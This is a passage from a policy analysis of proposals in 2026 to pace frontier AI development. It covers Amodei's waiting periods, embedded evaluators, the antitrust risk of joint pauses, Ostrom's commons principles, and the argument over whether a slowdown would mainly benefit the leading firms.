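Assurance might be enough for Anthropic, which wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it would expect to slow down or pause if its closest competitors verifiably did the same. This is clearer than Hassabis's answer at Davos because it concerns what the company would do, not what it would advocate. But Anthropic did not commit to doing so, and it risks little by stating an expectation while nobody can verify a pause.

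### From a petition to a waiting period

In their July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. Common knowledge is useful in a stag hunt, where each player needs to know that the others see the danger too. But most signatories cannot commit their employers, and the statement contains no promise to slow down.

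*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

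Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers could learn much more about the dangers during a delay now than they could have three years ago.

Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Anthropic adopted the first step immediately and offered the evaluators desks, badges and laptops. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not endorse the plan. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because nobody will buy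 a dangerous product. This is the aviation argument, which is weakest for dangers that customers never see.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises them as follows:

1. Developers assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
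2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company.
4. Developers wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one.
5. Developers meet set safety thresholds before advancing further.

Anthropic has begun a 14-day version of the wait, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (*Anthropic*, 2026).

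How much a waiting period slows progress depends on how much each model speeds up work on the next. In a hypothetical case, a developer takes 180 days to build a model that doubles the speed of its research, and each later model doubles the speed again. During the waiting period, the developer keeps working with the older model.

| Waiting period | Days to build the second model | Days to build the third |
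|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 45 |
| 14 days | 97 | 52 |
| 60 days | 120 | 75 |
| 90 days | 135 | 90 |

Each wait adds half its own length to the next model's development time, so it has a proportionally larger effect as development speeds up, as a control rod should. A 60-day wait adds 30 days, which makes the second model take a third longer and the third two-thirds longer. But development still accelerates, because the first model takes 180 days, the second 120 and the third 75. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, made this objection to TechCrunch, saying that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

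Anthropic also delayed the start of training on its next model from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post hostile to the plan, reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" and said that no safety or security incident had caused it. Because six weeks is close to the median lead at the frontier, the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the summer's pauses, but delaying training does not reduce a company's sales until months later. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November.

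Amodei also hopes that competition can make developers more careful, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This changes a rival's incentives without any agreement between developers.

The evidence for the method is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates mention a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

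### May rivals agree to go slower?

Competition law makes Amodei's second step difficult. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn some kinds, including agreements between competitors to produce less, without hearing any justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could put a joint pause in this category.

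Even a court that weighed benefits against harms might not count safety as a benefit. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault" on the purpose of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards an agreement to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders, but a company's lawyers could not count on it.

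The legal risk depends on how developers design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and its rivals stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, more if each contracts separately with the same auditor, and the most if the companies sign a formal agreement.

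Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also evidence that the companies have an agreement. The legally safest pause therefore gives each developer the least reason to trust the others.

The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, distinguishes an agreement to slow down together from an agreement to do joint safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend under antitrust law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further and holds that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition.

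Officials have been sceptical about an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow developers to cooperate on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks. That policy might reassure companies that want to warn each other about a dangerous flaw, but it does not cover agreements about speed. Official guidance would not stop private lawsuits either.

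Four consumers filed one such lawsuit six days after Amodei's September essay, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They want an injunction and triple damages.

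According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down but object to doing it through a private agreement. The essay and Altman's reply set no maximum speed and no date, so it is hard to say what limit the companies allegedly agreed on.

A European case shows why regulators distrust such agreements. Carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. According to Clubic, they paid about $1 billion in fines. Their agreement prevented a race to the top, since competition might have led one of them to sell a cleaner car.

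Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. Hardin's remedy is therefore legally simpler than Ostrom's in this case, though in June Felstead thought Congress was unlikely to act soon.

### Ostrom's principles at the frontier

Ostrom's first principle requires clear boundaries. Törbel's villagers knew which of them could graze cows, but there is no agreed list of frontier developers. The lawsuit names four companies, and the White House accord has six signatories, one of which, Nvidia, mainly supplies the others with chips. Neither group includes a Chinese developer. Other companies can catch up to within months of the frontier, so the list would also need frequent revision.

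The rules should also suit local conditions and share the burden fairly. A fixed waiting period most slows the developer whose models do the largest share of its research. That is reasonable if the same developer creates most of the danger, but a rival that relies more on human researchers would catch up during the wait.

The third principle, that people bound by the rules can help change them, is the easiest to meet. Developers already write proposals and lobby legislators. But most of the people an AI disaster would harm have no say in the rules.

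Embedded evaluators partly meet the fourth principle, monitoring. They can watch training and internal use, which tests of finished models miss, and Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with them. In Alanya, the fisher whose turn it was saw the cheating himself, but an evaluator inside Anthropic can reassure OpenAI only if OpenAI learns what the evaluator found.

Sharing everything would reveal how close each company was to its next model, which could intensify the race and add to the antitrust risk. Evaluators could instead report only whether a company had kept its promises, though a company that gives them access voluntarily can withdraw it.

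Under Ostrom's fifth principle, penalties start small and grow. No regulator can now fine a US developer simply for advancing too fast, and a developer that agrees with its rivals to slow down runs a greater legal risk than one that speeds up alone. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could extend a waiting period, which might serve as a light penalty, or block a model, which might serve as a heavy one.

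Competing developers need a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A court adjudicated for the water companies of the Raymond Basin, but no institution has that job for AI developers.

The seventh principle is that outside governments accept the users' right to make rules. Competition law is an obstacle to this, at least for rules about speed. The eighth is that local groups work inside larger ones. This resembles Amodei's progression from companies to democracies to the world, but so far only the work inside individual companies has progressed far.

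Frontier developers therefore clearly meet one of Ostrom's principles and partly meet another, which puts them with the cases she classed as failures. The comparison is a little unfair because developers have barely started to govern themselves, while Alanya's fishers needed about ten years to work out their rules. But the fishers' boats were not improving rapidly during those years, and Ostrom and her colleagues expected self-government to be harder when technology changes fast.

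### The accord and the talks with China

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only arrangement of 2026 that several developers signed together. According to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump on 29 September. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

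Because the accord leaves each company free to choose its own pace, it is easier to defend under competition law but less useful against a race. In Gan's model, developers that devote more computing power to safety respond by speeding up their other research, but the risk still falls.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue their dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel may stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either country builds or show how fast the other is advancing.

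| Measure | Does it limit speed? | Whom does it cover? | Would anyone see a breach? | What is the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* statement | No | Nobody | It contains no promise to break | None |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slightly | Anthropic | Its evaluators could | Bad publicity |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Anthropic and OpenAI, by choice | Yes, if a company withdrew access | Bad publicity |
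| White House accord | No | Six companies, by choice | Auditors could | None in law |
| US–China channel and dialogue | No | Two governments | Perhaps, if one failed to report a known incident | None announced |
| Amodei's proposed law | Yes | Frontier developers within reach of US law | Evaluators and auditors could | Regulators could block a model |

### Would a slowdown mainly help the leaders?

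Ferguson's "moat" is the protection rules can give companies already at the top. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) makes the same objection as David Sacks about compliance costs, and adds that large firms can influence common standards more easily than newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request "a ruse". Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

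Developers could profit from slowing down together even if AI were perfectly safe. If two companies each earn 100 and spend 60 on keeping up with each other, an agreement to spend 30 would raise each one's profit from 40 to 70. Their customers would wait longer for better models and get nothing in return. Developers would also gain from slowing down together if they faced a real dilemma over safety, so we can't tell from the gain alone whether they face one or would only be raising their profits at customers' expense.

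The terms of an agreement are better evidence of whether it is a cartel or a safety measure. A cartel would try to control prices, limit releases to customers or keep out new competitors. A safety agreement would restrict dangerous steps, such as using an untested model to build its successor, and would exempt companies far behind the frontier.

Amodei's proposals look more like the second kind. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies. The proposals in his November essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, would let states adopt stricter rules in most areas and would not protect a company from lawsuits just because it had complied with the law. An industry seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

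Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He points out that its lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. Common Dreams reports that this bill would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Bullock suggests testing Anthropic's commitment by having someone write the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

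### Developers outside the agreement

If American companies slowed down, others could take the lead. Amodei thinks the leading US models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker. If Chinese developers kept their speed, each month of American delay would shorten that lead by a month. Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two", and the first year would use up a twelve-month lead.

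His reply is to slow China too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his measures, including export limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against model theft and copying. Developers that learn from the leaders' models would also slow down somewhat if the leaders did.

These measures may protect the second step of his plan but undermine the third. A country that expects an agreement to keep it behind has little reason to sign, just as a struggling developer gains more than the leader by rushing. China's state media objected to the plan on similar grounds. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times described it as an attempt to exclude China from governing AI. China Daily wrote that a framework without China "is not quite global".

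Hassabis supported Amodei's September call, but Google still released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The releases broke no agreement, because none existed.

### The public's part in the bargain

An agreement that suited every developer in the world could still be too risky for everyone else, because the companies would stop only where stopping served their own interests. Amodei accepts that society must have a say in how people use AI and argues that pacing would give society time to deliberate, but the companies could still decide how much time to allow.

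Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a much stricter limit. The bill they introduced in September would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. Amodei opposes a halt because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive people of its benefits.

Legislation could represent outsiders better than a private agreement, but regulators may also fail them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Approving models one by one might therefore give companies an official endorsement without changing what they do. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials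 who could shut it down.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have called for a bill to address fears about AI. The bill would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. In September, Trump called the idea that AI could take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX".
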